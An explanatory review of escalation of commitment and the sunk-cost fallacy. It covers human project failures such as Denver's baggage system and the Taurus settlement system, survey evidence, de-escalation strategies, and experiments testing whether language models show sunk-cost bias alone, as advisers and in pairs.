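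The main project cause was that the airport could not open without a way to move bags, and for a long time the automated system was the only one available. Mayor Webb's promise to wait for it was a social cause because he made it in public. United's stake in the technology was an organisational cause, and it outlasted the mayor's commitment. The psychological causes are harder to see from outside. A visible future cost and a working alternative were the main reasons the citywide system ended.

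United kept using its part of the system for outgoing flights for ten more years, despite regular breakdowns. In 2005 it decided to shut the system down to save $1m a month in maintenance. Its lease still required it to pay the city $60m a year until 2025. Unless United could renegotiate, it owed that money whether or not it used the system, so the payments were as irrelevant to the decision as money already spent.

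### How often software projects escalate

*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) uses a survey of information systems auditors to estimate how common escalation is, which two famous failures cannot show. The survey counted a project as escalating if it continued past the point at which the auditor believed the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. The frequency estimates use the 361 respondents who had at least three years of experience and had worked with at least five projects.

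Of these auditors, 81% said that at least one of their last five projects had escalated. The average was 1.92 out of five, or 38%. For all the projects in their careers, the auditors reported an average of 30%, and their average guess for software projects in general was 38%. Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and 15 months or more in half of the cases.

The auditors also described individual projects, 243 that had escalated and 91 that had not. They judged 23% of the escalated projects to be completed and successful, compared with 84% of the others. Among projects that went over budget, the average overrun was 156% for those that escalated and 18% for those that did not. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because the comparison group consisted of projects that had gone so smoothly that nobody questioned continuing them.

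Keil and colleagues then tested which conditions distinguished the two groups. They reported odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of escalation rise when a condition is present. An odds ratio of 4 would raise an even chance of escalation to 80%, and an odds ratio of 21 would raise it to about 95%.

| Condition, as the auditor saw it | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
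| Pull towards finishing a project that is nearly complete | 21.3 | 8.1–53.8 |
| Project staff know things that their superiors don't | 7.3 | 2.5–21.1 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 4.2 | 2.1–8.2 |
| Staff's goals differ from the organisation's | 3.7 | 1.2–11.5 |
| Wish to look right to others | 3.6 | 1.5–8.4 |
| Wish to justify the decision to oneself | 1.2 | 0.5–2.8 |

Nearness to completion also mattered more than past spending in Conlon and Garland's experiment, which separated the two. The survey could not separate them as cleanly, because auditors who reported one tended to report the other (a correlation of 0.51) and Keil and colleagues put them in different statistical models. The sunk-cost figure may therefore partly reflect nearness to completion. The weak result for self-justification means little, because an auditor can hardly observe what a manager privately needs to believe.

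The frequency estimates have problems too. Companies may send auditors mainly to troubled projects, which would make the estimates too high. But companies that employ such auditors may also run their projects better than most, as Keil and colleagues noted, which would make the estimates too low. The auditors were also judging in hindsight, and someone who knows that a project failed can easily believe that it should have ended a year earlier.

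### Ways to de-escalate

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, experimentally tested several methods for reducing commitment to a losing course of action. Three were effective: setting minimum targets in advance, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they made the decision rather than by the outcome.

Minimum targets work as a stopping rule. Before launching a product, a company might agree to withdraw it if sales or market share stay below a certain level. It is easier to be strict at that stage because nobody has a failure to defend yet.

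However, the rule can give the wrong answer if its trigger is a cap on total spending, because the cap counts sunk costs. Under a $90m cap, the owner in the earlier example would have to abandon a project that needs only $10m more and would return $15m. A better rule would require the owner to recalculate forward value when spending reaches the cap, or would set a limit on the expected cost to complete. An adviser can easily draft such a rule at the start of a project, though someone with authority has to enforce it.

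The evidence for making failure less threatening is mixed. Barton and colleagues found that reassuring people about their original decision did not reduce escalation, but in Denver the word "backup" seems to have made it easier for officials to retreat. An adviser can easily offer this kind of help, for example by explaining that a project was a reasonable bet given what people knew at the time.

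Judging people by how they make decisions has held up less well. FORRT's entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They used materials closely matched to the originals and did not reproduce the effects, then ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the treatment. An adviser also has little control over how an organisation evaluates its managers.

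Another method is to give the second decision to a different person. Barton and colleagues found conditional support for it, but the London Stock Exchange's experience shows how it can fail. In 1986 the exchange began work on Taurus, a computerised system for settling share trades, with a budget of £6m. It dropped the project in early 1989 and relaunched it later that year at £50m. Peter Rawlins became chief executive that November. He had not chosen Taurus and doubted it from the start, yet he let it run for more than three years. When he asked about it, people told him, "Don't touch it, please." His case suggests that a newcomer also needs evidence and enough authority to use it.

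Rawlins got the evidence from outside reviewers, though not from the first review. In August 1991 the consultancy Coopers & Lybrand, which already had a partner overseeing Taurus, reported that the project was still feasible and could be ready by April 1993. By October 1991 the exchange had spent the whole £50m. A year later Rawlins refused a request for 18 more Coopers consultants and asked Andersen Consulting to examine the project. Andersen reported that the system was "not designed, let alone built" and needed another three years.

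Rawlins then asked Coopers for a second opinion, because he expected the board to dismiss Andersen's. This time Coopers broadly agreed. Rawlins also showed that the exchange could manage with its existing system while it built a simpler one. "Forget the money," he told the board. "It is the time." The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993, after spending more than £80m, and Rawlins resigned the same day. Securities firms had spent an estimated £400m preparing for Taurus.

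Outside reviews preceded the exits from projects in Denver and London and from a Californian child-support system. Officials cancelled the Californian system in November 1997, ten months after an independent firm reported that its problems might never be solved. Because these are case histories, they cannot show how often a review leads managers to stop. Still, an adviser could supply much of what the useful reviews contained: a fresh estimate of the cost to complete, the cost of each month's delay and a workable alternative. The adviser would need independent information. Andersen examined the system itself, whereas an AI model given only a project manager's description depends on that manager's view.

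### Selection and hindsight

Researchers and journalists know about Shoreham and Denver because the projects failed so expensively, which makes it hard to learn from them what causes failure. Managers of successful projects also make public promises, protect their budgets and insist in bad months that the work is nearly done. Researchers can't tell whether this behaviour contributes to failure unless they also look for it in projects that succeeded. The survey by Keil and colleagues included a comparison group, but the projects in that group had never been in doubt. Comparing troubled projects that recovered with those that did not would be more informative.

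Hindsight also makes the right time to stop look more obvious than it was. The New York State Comptroller called Shoreham "a financial debacle that could have been avoided", but added that a fair judgment has to consider the context in which LILCO's managers made their decisions. The managers were right that the plant could get a licence, and the federal regulator granted one for full-power operation in April 1989, after the company had agreed to give up the plant.

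The law that set up the public authority gave a weak reason for closing Shoreham: rates would probably keep rising to pay for construction if the plant went into service. Customers paid for most of the construction anyway, and an average household's bills in 1994 included $424 for a plant that produced nothing. The danger of an accident and the difficulty of evacuating Long Island were better reasons.

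A project can also continue long after it stops being worthwhile without anyone reasoning badly. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation of how managers recommit resources, in which escalation occurred without any decision errors. Overruns are therefore weak evidence that managers were counting sunk costs.

Some projects that auditors thought should have been stopped or redirected still succeeded. In the survey, auditors judged that 55 of the 243 escalated projects were completed and successful. Keil and Robey (1999) argue in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* that the fate of a troubled project often depends on how well managers redirect it. An adviser who recommended abandoning every escalated project would have been right about many of them, but would probably have ended some that were worth finishing.

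## Tests that add past spending to a model's prompt

The simplest way to test whether sunk costs affect a language model's answers is to give it the same decision twice, once with a statement of past spending and once without. In most such tests, the statement has changed few or no answers, but several of the tests could have detected only a very large effect.

Some early tests had no comparison prompt without past spending. In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz asked three models whether they would stay at a casino table where they had lost money or move to another. GPT-4o gave the answer they counted as correct 82% of the time. Llama 3.1 sometimes chose to stay, and once explained, "I have already invested $500 in chips". That sounds like sunk-cost reasoning, but without a version in which the player had lost nothing, we can't tell whether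 the losses affected the choice.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used paired prompts to test 20 models for 30 biases. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment and 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

### PsyAgentBench

A model's training text includes famous psychology experiments and their results, so a model that responds as people did may only be repeating what is in that text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) presents PsyAgentBench, a set of tests designed to distinguish this repetition from a real tendency. The prompts varied in whether they named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook scenario or an invented project with the same structure.

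Bose also varied the persona, a character or role that the prompt assigns to the model. One persona was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony. Another was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. Some prompts had no persona.

Together these variations make 12 conditions. Bose ran the sunk-cost test on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and collected 160 answers per condition. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model continued when the prompt mentioned past investment.

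| Scenario | Experiment named | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Textbook | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Invented | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Invented | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The three nonzero differences correspond to one, two and three answers out of 160. Before running the tests, Bose had set a human baseline of about 35 points, a rough summary of studies that disagree widely. Even so, the model's effect is tiny compared with that baseline and with the 69 points that Arkes and Blumer found for the radar-blank plane.

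Naming the experiment in the prompt changed gpt-oss-120B's behaviour in other PsyAgentBench tests, but not in the sunk-cost test. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer and often go along with it. The model never went along when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model went along in 83% of its answers to the textbook version, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

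Bose suggests that people's sunk-cost behaviour may depend on motives such as pride and anticipated regret, which may have no direct counterpart in a text prompt, but accepts that a behavioural experiment cannot establish this. Another possible explanation is that the scenarios made the answer obvious.

### Scenarios that leave no room for an effect

Bose states in the scenarios that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. A sensible reader would abandon the project whether or not the prompt also mentioned past spending. This can produce a floor effect, in which the test fails to detect a bias because nearly every answer is already "stop".

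Bose found no difference between the two versions in nine of 12 conditions, so the model must have given the same answer almost every time. Given what the scenarios said, that answer was presumably to stop. Bose's table gives only the differences between the versions, so a zero could also mean that the model continued half the time in both. But if the model continued in anything from a fifth to a half of its answers, two sets of 160 answers would match exactly only about one time in 20, which makes nine matches in 12 conditions very unlikely.

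An earlier paper, *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025), used GPT-4 to generate over 1,000 scenarios about decisions such as whether to keep a gym membership or stay on a degree course after a bad experience. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 on these scenarios, allowing only "yes" or "no" answers. For the three models with separately published rates, the rate of choosing to continue was at its floor of 0% when the prompt left out past spending.

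When the prompt included past spending, models without a persona still never chose to continue. GPT-4o continued in 1.9% of scenarios (about 20) with an agreeable persona and in 0.8% with an extraverted one. The agreeable persona alone did not cause this, because GPT-4o with that persona never continued when the prompt left out past spending. He and Liu concluded that the sunk cost fallacy had minimal influence, but their data support the narrower conclusion that past spending almost never overturned a clear case for stopping.

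A test like this can miss a bias that is too small to change the model's recommendation. Suppose a model treats the $90m already spent on the owner's project as if it added $2m to the value of finishing. When finishing returned $6m, forward value was −$5m. The model would still recommend stopping, because −$5m + $2m is below zero, and the test would record no bias. If finishing returned $10m instead, forward value would be −$1m, and the same bias would lead the model to recommend finishing.

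A null result in a lopsided scenario therefore shows only that any bias is smaller than the gap between the options. That still limits how much the bias can lose on a single decision. A bias worth $2m changes the answer only when the options are within $2m of each other, so it can't make an owner throw away $50m. But people probably most want advice on close decisions, and an adviser with this bias would get many of them wrong in the same direction.

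Stating the prospects in the prompt also removes one way past spending can affect a decision. A model that had to forecast the prospects itself from a messy description might be more optimistic about a project with past spending, as people were about the radar-blank plane. When the prompt already describes the prospects as poor, past spending has little chance to make the model more optimistic.

The floor objection has limits, because the radar-blank plane was also a poor project and most students who read about past spending still chose to finish it. gpt-oss-120B also moved far from an extreme in PsyAgentBench's framing test, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The model almost always took the safe option when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it cut that share to 37.5% for losses and left it at 99.4% for gains. However, the two options in the classic framing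 problem have equal expected value, whereas in the sunk-cost test, naming the experiment would have had to outweigh a stated reason to stop.

### When choices stay the same and probabilities move

Even when a model always gives the same answer, researchers can look for smaller effects if they can see how close it came to giving the other one. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a question with a list of possible answers and, instead of writing text, returns a probability for each answer for other software to use.

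Jev received the original investment task from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version, each with and without prior investment. The two answers were also presented in both orders, in case Jev favoured whichever came first. Each of the eight combinations ran 250 times, for a total of 2,000 responses.

Jev rejected investment in all 2,000. But the average probability that it assigned to investing rose every time the prompt included prior investment:

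| Task | First answer listed | Without prior investment | With prior investment | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.00% | 7.12% | 6.12 |
| Original | Yes | 1.00% | 5.92% | 4.92 |
| Edited | No | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.16 |
| Edited | Yes | 0.00% | 9.39% | 9.39 |

Jev's choice is the answer with the highest probability. With two answers, the choice changes only if the probability of investing passes 50%, so a rise from 1% to 7% does not affect it.

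Even an effect as large as the one in people could stay hidden in this way. Among the students who read about the radar-blank plane, the odds of investing were 10 to 50 without past spending and 41 to 7 with it, or about 29 times higher. Jev's odds on the original task started at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 29 would raise the probability of investing to only 23%, and Jev would still have rejected investment every time. Jev's odds actually rose by a factor of 6 to 8, so on this measure past spending influenced Jev less than it influenced the students.

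The comparison is rough because it sets the share of people who said yes against one model's probability. The students' two versions also differed in how close the plane was to completion. If the original task Jev received kept that difference, part of the rise could be a reasonable response to a project that needs little more money.

The effect of past spending on a closer decision is also hard to predict. If past spending always multiplied Jev's odds by 6 to 8, it would raise an even chance of investing to 86% or more. If it always added about 6 points, it would raise an even chance to only 56%. The edited task gives a reason to doubt that the factor is constant. Its starting probability rounds to 0.00%, so the factor would be in the thousands, which seems unlikely to carry over to other decisions. Only a test with closer options could show how large the effect would be.

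Jev's result is also a reason to give the earlier null results less weight. He and Liu set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks from a model's possible answers, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest continuation. Their test would therefore not have detected a shift like Jev's.

Bose used a temperature of 0.7, which allows some unlikely answers but fewer than the raw probabilities would. If a model that answers in one word had Jev's probabilities on the original task, its expected number of "continue" answers in 160 would rise from about zero to three or four at that temperature. With 160 answers, that difference of roughly 2 percentage points is barely distinguishable from zero. The calculation is less exact for a model that writes out its reasoning first, but it suggests that PsyAgentBench could have missed an effect of this size.

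Such a shift matters when software acts on a probability threshold, but not when a person asks one question and sees only the model's choice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a human. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a human, even though automatic handling is still the most likely option.

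The same problem could arise if a company closed any project to which Jev gave less than a 5% probability of investment and sent the rest to a committee. On the original task, the average project with no past spending would get 1% and be closed, while the average one with past spending would get 6% or 7% and go to the committee. The committee would then be reviewing projects because money had already been spent on them. Ranking projects by probability would cause a similar distortion by moving those with past spending up the list.

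Probabilities matter for ordinary chat models too. If a model's chance of recommending investment rises from 1% to 7%, about one more user in every 17 gets the wrong advice. Malberg and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later work measure these probabilities as well as the models' choices. They had models answer on scales of seven or 11 points, which can also reveal small shifts because a model can move a step towards continuing without reversing its decision.

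### How much depends on the wording

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Pagliaro (2026) used paired prompts to test eight models for eleven biases. Bose, who compares the study with PsyAgentBench, reports that the sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight models. This makes it less likely that the null result is specific to gpt-oss-120B.

Pagliaro also separated statistical uncertainty, which comes from the randomness in a model's answers, from uncertainty due to wording. Another equally good description of the same decision might have given a different result. For most of the biases, wording was the larger source of uncertainty.

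As an invented example, suppose a researcher words the same decision in three ways and finds sunk-cost effects of 4, 11 and −3 percentage points, an average of 4. If each figure comes from 1,000 answers to prompts that mention past spending and 1,000 to prompts that don't, and the model continues about a quarter of the time, the standard error of that average is only about 1 point, so the effect looks solid. But the three wordings are a small sample of the possible wordings, and their results vary widely. If the researcher treats each wording as one observation, the standard error is about 4 points, and the effect could easily be zero.

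More answers to the same prompts would reduce the first error but not the second. Many of the effects in Pagliaro's study were significant in an analysis of the individual answers but failed the stricter test across wordings.

The Jev results need the same caution. For the original task with "No" listed first, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in probability runs from 6.01 to 6.23 points. This narrow interval covers only repeated runs of one prompt. Reversing the order of the answers changed the estimate by 1.2 points, and moving to the edited task changed it by around 3 to 4. The rise appeared in all four comparisons, so its direction is fairly secure for these two tasks, but its size on a third task is unknown.

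Familiar wording can also make a model look better than it is. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev on a well-known probability problem in which people often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and an adapted version incorrectly in all 500. They then wrote 30 more versions, and Jev got 11 of them right every time and 9 wrong every time. On the sunk-cost task, Jev chose correctly in both the original and the edited version, but two scenarios are very few given how much the results varied across the 30 versions of the probability problem.

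Some larger benchmarks are less useful because they don't report sunk cost separately. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined sunk cost with anchoring, status quo bias and neglect of base rates into one judgment score for three models. Status quo bias means preferring an option because it is already in place, whether or not anyone has spent money on it. A combined score can hide effects that go in opposite directions, and there are signs that this happens. Malberg and colleagues found that models on average leaned away from the status quo, while most of the biases tested appeared in the same direction as in humans.

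Huang and colleagues also took their judgment scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which gives models larger reasoning budgets, uses five scenarios about escalation from the same collection. GPT-4o filled in the details of those scenarios. A weakness in them would affect all three studies, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

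### Mental accounting

Not every test has found an effect near zero. Some of the exceptions come from research on mental accounting, the habit of treating money for different purposes as if it were in separate accounts. Someone who has paid for a theatre ticket may feel that the account for that evening is in deficit until they have seen the play. Skipping the play would mean closing the account at a loss, which is one explanation for why sunk costs influence people's decisions.

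In 2024 Leng, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, examined mental accounting in language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. The models valued gains and losses much as people do, including a stronger response to losses, in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. If loss framing contributes to a sunk-cost effect, a test that finds no effect in English may not hold for someone who asks the same question in Spanish.

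*Do LLMs Keep Mental Accounts?* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested sunk costs directly. Imperatrice and colleagues report that it found effects, but that their strength and direction varied between models and conditions. The difference in direction means that mentioning past spending sometimes made a model less willing to continue.

This reverse effect would also be a mistake. If finishing the $90m project returns $15m, the owner should finish it, and an adviser that recommends stopping because the owner has already spent so much would cost the owner $4m. A model could plausibly learn this mistake from what people write about sunk costs. Much of that writing warns against letting them influence decisions, so the model might treat a large figure for past spending as a sign that it should recommend stopping, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

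The tests in which models already stopped nearly every time could hardly have detected a reverse effect, where past spending makes a model stop more often. To find one, a researcher needs scenarios in which continuing is the better choice.

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict one another:

| Study | Models | Decision | Effect of mentioning past spending |
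|---|---|---|---|
| Bose | gpt-oss-120B | Projects with stated poor prospects | −1.9 to +0.6 points in choices |
| He and Liu | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models | Gym memberships, degrees and similar, after a bad experience | None without a persona, at most +1.9 points with one |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Jev | An unattractive investment, original and edited | None in choices, +4.9 to +9.4 points in probabilities |
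| Pagliaro | Eight models | Paired prompts in several wordings | Weak to negligible |
| Chen and colleagues | Several models | Mental-accounting tasks | Varies in strength and direction |

When the prompt makes a strong case for stopping, models stop, and mentioning past spending seldom changes that. The students in Arkes and Blumer's radar-blank plane study did worse. There is much less evidence about decisions where the options are close or continuing is right, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that models may differ from one another on these. None of these tests shows whether it matters who made the first investment, which Barkett and colleagues examined separately.

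### Whether newer models differ

Apart from Jev, the models named in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Research on related biases has found mixed results on whether newer models do at least as well.

The working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compares several families of models across versions and sizes, using experiments originally designed for people. On questions about beliefs, such as judging a probability, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced.

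*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares 20 models on risky choices and finds a different split, between models trained to reason before answering and conversational models. The reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff, and their choices did not depend on whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. The conversational models were less rational, and their choices changed with this wording. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be a key part of the difference.

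Neither study is about sunk costs, but together they suggest that a model's response to them may depend on the kind of question. A reasoning model should do well when the prompt gives the cost to finish, the return and the value of stopping, because the decision is then a calculation. A founder who asks whether to give up on two years of work, without providing figures, is asking something closer to a question about preferences, and a more advanced model might answer it more as a person would. The prompt tests so far have mostly used the first kind of question, or have stated that the prospects were poor.

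One study suggests that past effort affects recent models in other settings. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that eight of nine models were less likely to switch strategy after a record of dead ends than after a neutral record. A model that ignores a sentence about past spending may therefore still be slow to abandon a failing approach.

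## Tests that change a model's role, responsibility or partners

Staw's students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. A language model can also make the first choice itself, or it can inherit someone else's, advise the person in charge, discuss the decision with another model, or play a character whose career depends on it. Barkett and colleagues tested all these arrangements on o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Over 6,500 trials, o4-mini moved money away from failing divisions when it decided alone, and often towards them when it worked with a partner or played an executive with a personal stake. The result for o4-mini deciding alone is the most reliable, because the other studies have puzzling figures or lack a control.

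### Who made the first decision

In the first study, o4-mini played the executive in Staw's case. In half of the 2,000 trials it chose which division got the first $10m, and in the other half it read that a predecessor had chosen. The table shows how much of the later $20m it gave to the division that had received the $10m.

| | o4-mini, own choice | o4-mini, predecessor's choice | Staw's students, own choice |
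|---|---|---|---|
| After failure | $4.65m | $5.18m | $12.96m |
| After success | $14.41m | $14.19m | $9.20m |

o4-mini gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, and slightly less when it had chosen that division itself. This reverses Staw's result, in which people gave more to a failing division if they had chosen it.

Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment", but Staw's task has no correct answer, so we can conclude only that o4-mini followed recent results.

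The averages also show whether the first $10m affected the later allocation, because the other division got the rest of the $20m. When a predecessor had made the first choice, a declining division received $5.18m if it had the earlier funding and $5.81m ($20m − $14.19m) if it didn't. When o4-mini had made the choice, the figures were $4.65m and $5.59m. Earlier funding therefore slightly reduced what a declining division got. Among Staw's responsible students, it raised the amount from $10.80m to $12.96m.

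This comparison assumes that a declining division looks equally bad in both versions of the case. The figures for the predecessor's choice are more reliable because Barkett and colleagues randomised which division the predecessor had picked, whereas o4-mini may have nearly always picked the same one when it made the choice itself.

The effect of responsibility is harder to interpret. The gap between $4.65m and $5.18m is less than 3% of the budget. It is also about half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable effect among people, but the standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers vary across repeats of the same kind of prompt, and o4-mini's varied little.

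The prompts differed in job pressure as well as responsibility. Instead of requiring signatures, as Staw did, Barkett and colleagues told the model that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. They gave o4-mini no such warning when it inherited the decision. A threat of dismissal could make the model more cautious about any declining division, whoever had chosen it.

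The model may also have recognised the experiment, since the prompts kept Staw's divisions, his sums of money and, for the inherited decision, the year 1967. If so, it might have given the answer that textbooks recommend. Recognising a study does not necessarily make a model act more like the original participants. *Bias Cascade* (2026), which examines how well language models reproduce human effects in simulations, found no improvement in the simulations when the models received historical material about classic studies.

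In their escalation test of 20 models, Malberg and colleagues also varied who had made the decision. They gave each model a description of a past business decision and evidence that it should have gone differently, then asked how strongly the model intended to change the decision, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One version of the prompt says that the model made the decision itself, and the other says that somebody else did. The versions don't differ in how much anyone has spent, so the test measures the effect of responsibility, not a sunk-cost effect.

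The score is the model's answer for someone else's decision minus its answer for its own, divided by the larger of the two. If a model answers 80% for someone else's decision and 70% for its own, its score is (80 − 70) ÷ 80 = 0.125. A positive score means the model is more attached to its own decision.

| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.07 |
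| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 |
| Mistral Large | 0.15 | WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | Phi-3.5 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.10 | Yi-Large | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.09 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small | 0.08 | WizardLM-2 7B | 0.00 |

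The average score was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for anchoring and 0.01 for a program that picked answers at random. No model scored clearly below zero. Several of the smallest models had some of the lowest scores, but size doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4o mini scored higher than GPT-4o, and 01.AI's large model, Yi-Large, scored close to zero. Llama 3.2 1B's low score means little because the model failed to choose an option in a third of all the bias tests.

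It is hard to tell from these scores how differently a model would behave. A ten-point gap scores 0.5 when the answers are 10% and 20%, but only 0.1 when they are 90% and 100%. Because the prompts contain evidence against the original decision, many answers may sit near the top of the scale, where even a consistent ten-point gap produces a low score. An average of 0.12 could also come from a small bias in most scenarios or a large one in a few. Without human scores on the same scale, it is impossible to tell whether the models inherit the bias or amplify it.

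The two studies found small effects in opposite directions. o4-mini treated its own failing choice more harshly than a predecessor's, while most of the 20 models treated their own more leniently. Differences in set-up could explain this. o4-mini had a job at stake and had made a choice earlier in the same exercise, whereas the other models only read that they had made one.

Responsibility could also cause escalation by raising a model's forecasts. Choice-supportive bias is the habit of judging an option more favourably after choosing it, and Zhuang, Cao and colleagues examine it in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. An agent with this bias could keep funding its first choice because it expects too much of it, even if it ignores the money already spent. In o4-mini's case, the poor results evidently outweighed any such preference. Ownership may matter more after a long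 piece of work than after a single choice. In one arm of *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, agents reached a dead end through their own work.

### A model as adviser

In the second study by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini played a financial consultant. The company's financial vice-president had invested the first $10m without o4-mini's help. After five years of results, the vice-president asked for its opinion of a plan for the next $20m, which was either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. The table shows how often o4-mini supported the plan, with 500 trials in each cell.

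| Result of the first investment | Plan to reinvest | Plan to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5.6% (28) | 85.8% (429) |
| Failure | 0% (0) | 12.6% (63) |

After a failure, o4-mini also rejected the plan to switch in 437 of 500 trials, so the zero may reflect a tendency to reject most plans rather than good advice.

The results after a success are stranger, and suggest that o4-mini advised the vice-president to leave a division that had recovered. When deciding for itself, the model gave such a division more than 70% of the money.

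The paper's table calls the figures rates of "escalation support", so they might measure support for the original division rather than for the vice-president's plan. The 85.8% would then make sense, because o4-mini would usually have defended a successful division against a plan to leave it. But the 5.6% would mean that it almost never favoured the same division when the vice-president wanted to stay, so it would have been contradicting the vice-president in both cases.

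A tendency to compromise could explain part of the table. o4-mini split the money when it decided alone, so after a failure it might have rejected both plans as too extreme. But this tendency doesn't explain why it backed switching after a success. The paper refers readers to its code and results, and the scoring rule would settle the question.

On either reading, o4-mini never agreed to a plan to put more money into a failing division. The results don't show how much the earlier investment had to do with this, because every version included one. Also, only the failure trials mentioned that senior management was monitoring the decision because of concerns about past research performance, which is a hint to be careful.

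*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tests models as advisers to users who want to go ahead with an investment and argue with the model's first reply. The user responds with one of several messages chosen at random. Some express only enthusiasm. Another, labelled "sunk cost / commitment", mentions that the user has already spoken to the company a few times and is "quite far along in the process". The paper reports that models resisted pressure from motivated investors better than people did.

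Comparing the replies to that message with the replies to plain enthusiasm would nearly isolate the effect of past effort, but someone far along in a process also has less left to do. The case against a fraud is so strong that a floor effect could hide a bias.

### Two models deciding together

In the third study, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before the $20m was divided. All 500 trials involved a failing division and high responsibility for the first choice. Barkett and colleagues recorded escalation in 249 of the 251 trials (99.2%) in which the models were equals and decided jointly. They recorded it in 115 of the 249 trials (46.2%) in which one model, as vice-president, made the decision and the other, as an assistant, could only advise.

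Both rates are surprising because when o4-mini decided alone in the first study, it never gave a failing division of its own more than $8m of the $20m in 500 trials. If escalation means giving that division more than half the money, the rate for a model on its own was zero, and even the rate in the hierarchy was much higher. But the paper doesn't state how large a share counts as escalation.

The published averages don't help, because some of them must be wrong. The paper gives the share of the money that went to the consumer products division as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 between equals, which are the same figures as the escalation rates. Those two shares would produce an overall average of 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487.

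The overall average is probably the correct one, because it fits the published spread of the allocations and the average gap of $12.70m between the two divisions. The separate averages look like a copying mistake, so readers can't tell from the paper how much either kind of pair put into the failing division.

Escalation can't mean giving consumer products the larger share, either. If 72.8% of pairs had done that with an average gap of $12.70m, the division would have received at least 54% of the money overall, but it received 48.7%. Presumably the rates refer to whichever division had received the first $10m. The counts look sound, since they reproduce the paper's test statistic for the difference between the arrangements. The discussion lists this study among those in which the model decided rationally, but later describes its results as perhaps the most concerning.

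If the rates are right, either the conversation or the prompt could be the cause. Three rounds of messages might lead two models to agree on a bad plan, or the instructions given to equals might have encouraged both models to back the failing division from the start. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a single model the same instructions and having it write three rounds of notes to itself.

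Research on groups of models offers some support for the first explanation. *POIROT* (2026) reviews studies in which debate between models improved their accuracy on factual and reasoning tests, though a single model with a strong prompt did as well on most reasoning tasks. It also cites evidence that models working together conform and seek consensus.

Such agreement can occur without sycophancy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures between models working together. Of 456 records with such a failure, 156 showed models accepting weak reasoning too easily or making poor use of strong evidence. Sycophancy appeared in only one. A second model may therefore fail as a check because it doesn't examine the first one's argument.

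*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates a jury, found instead that the models were too hard to persuade. It recommends checking whether panel members' final votes match their first ones, since a match means the discussion achieved little. The same check would help explain the result from Barkett and colleagues, who don't report the models' opening proposals. If both models proposed backing the failing division in their first messages, the prompt was probably responsible. If they began near the $4.65m that o4-mini chose alone and finished much higher, the discussion was probably responsible.

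If discussion between the models causes escalation, a company that asks a second model to review the first one's recommendation would do better to collect independent recommendations from both before letting them see each other's. If the prompt causes it, both independent recommendations could be wrong in the same way.

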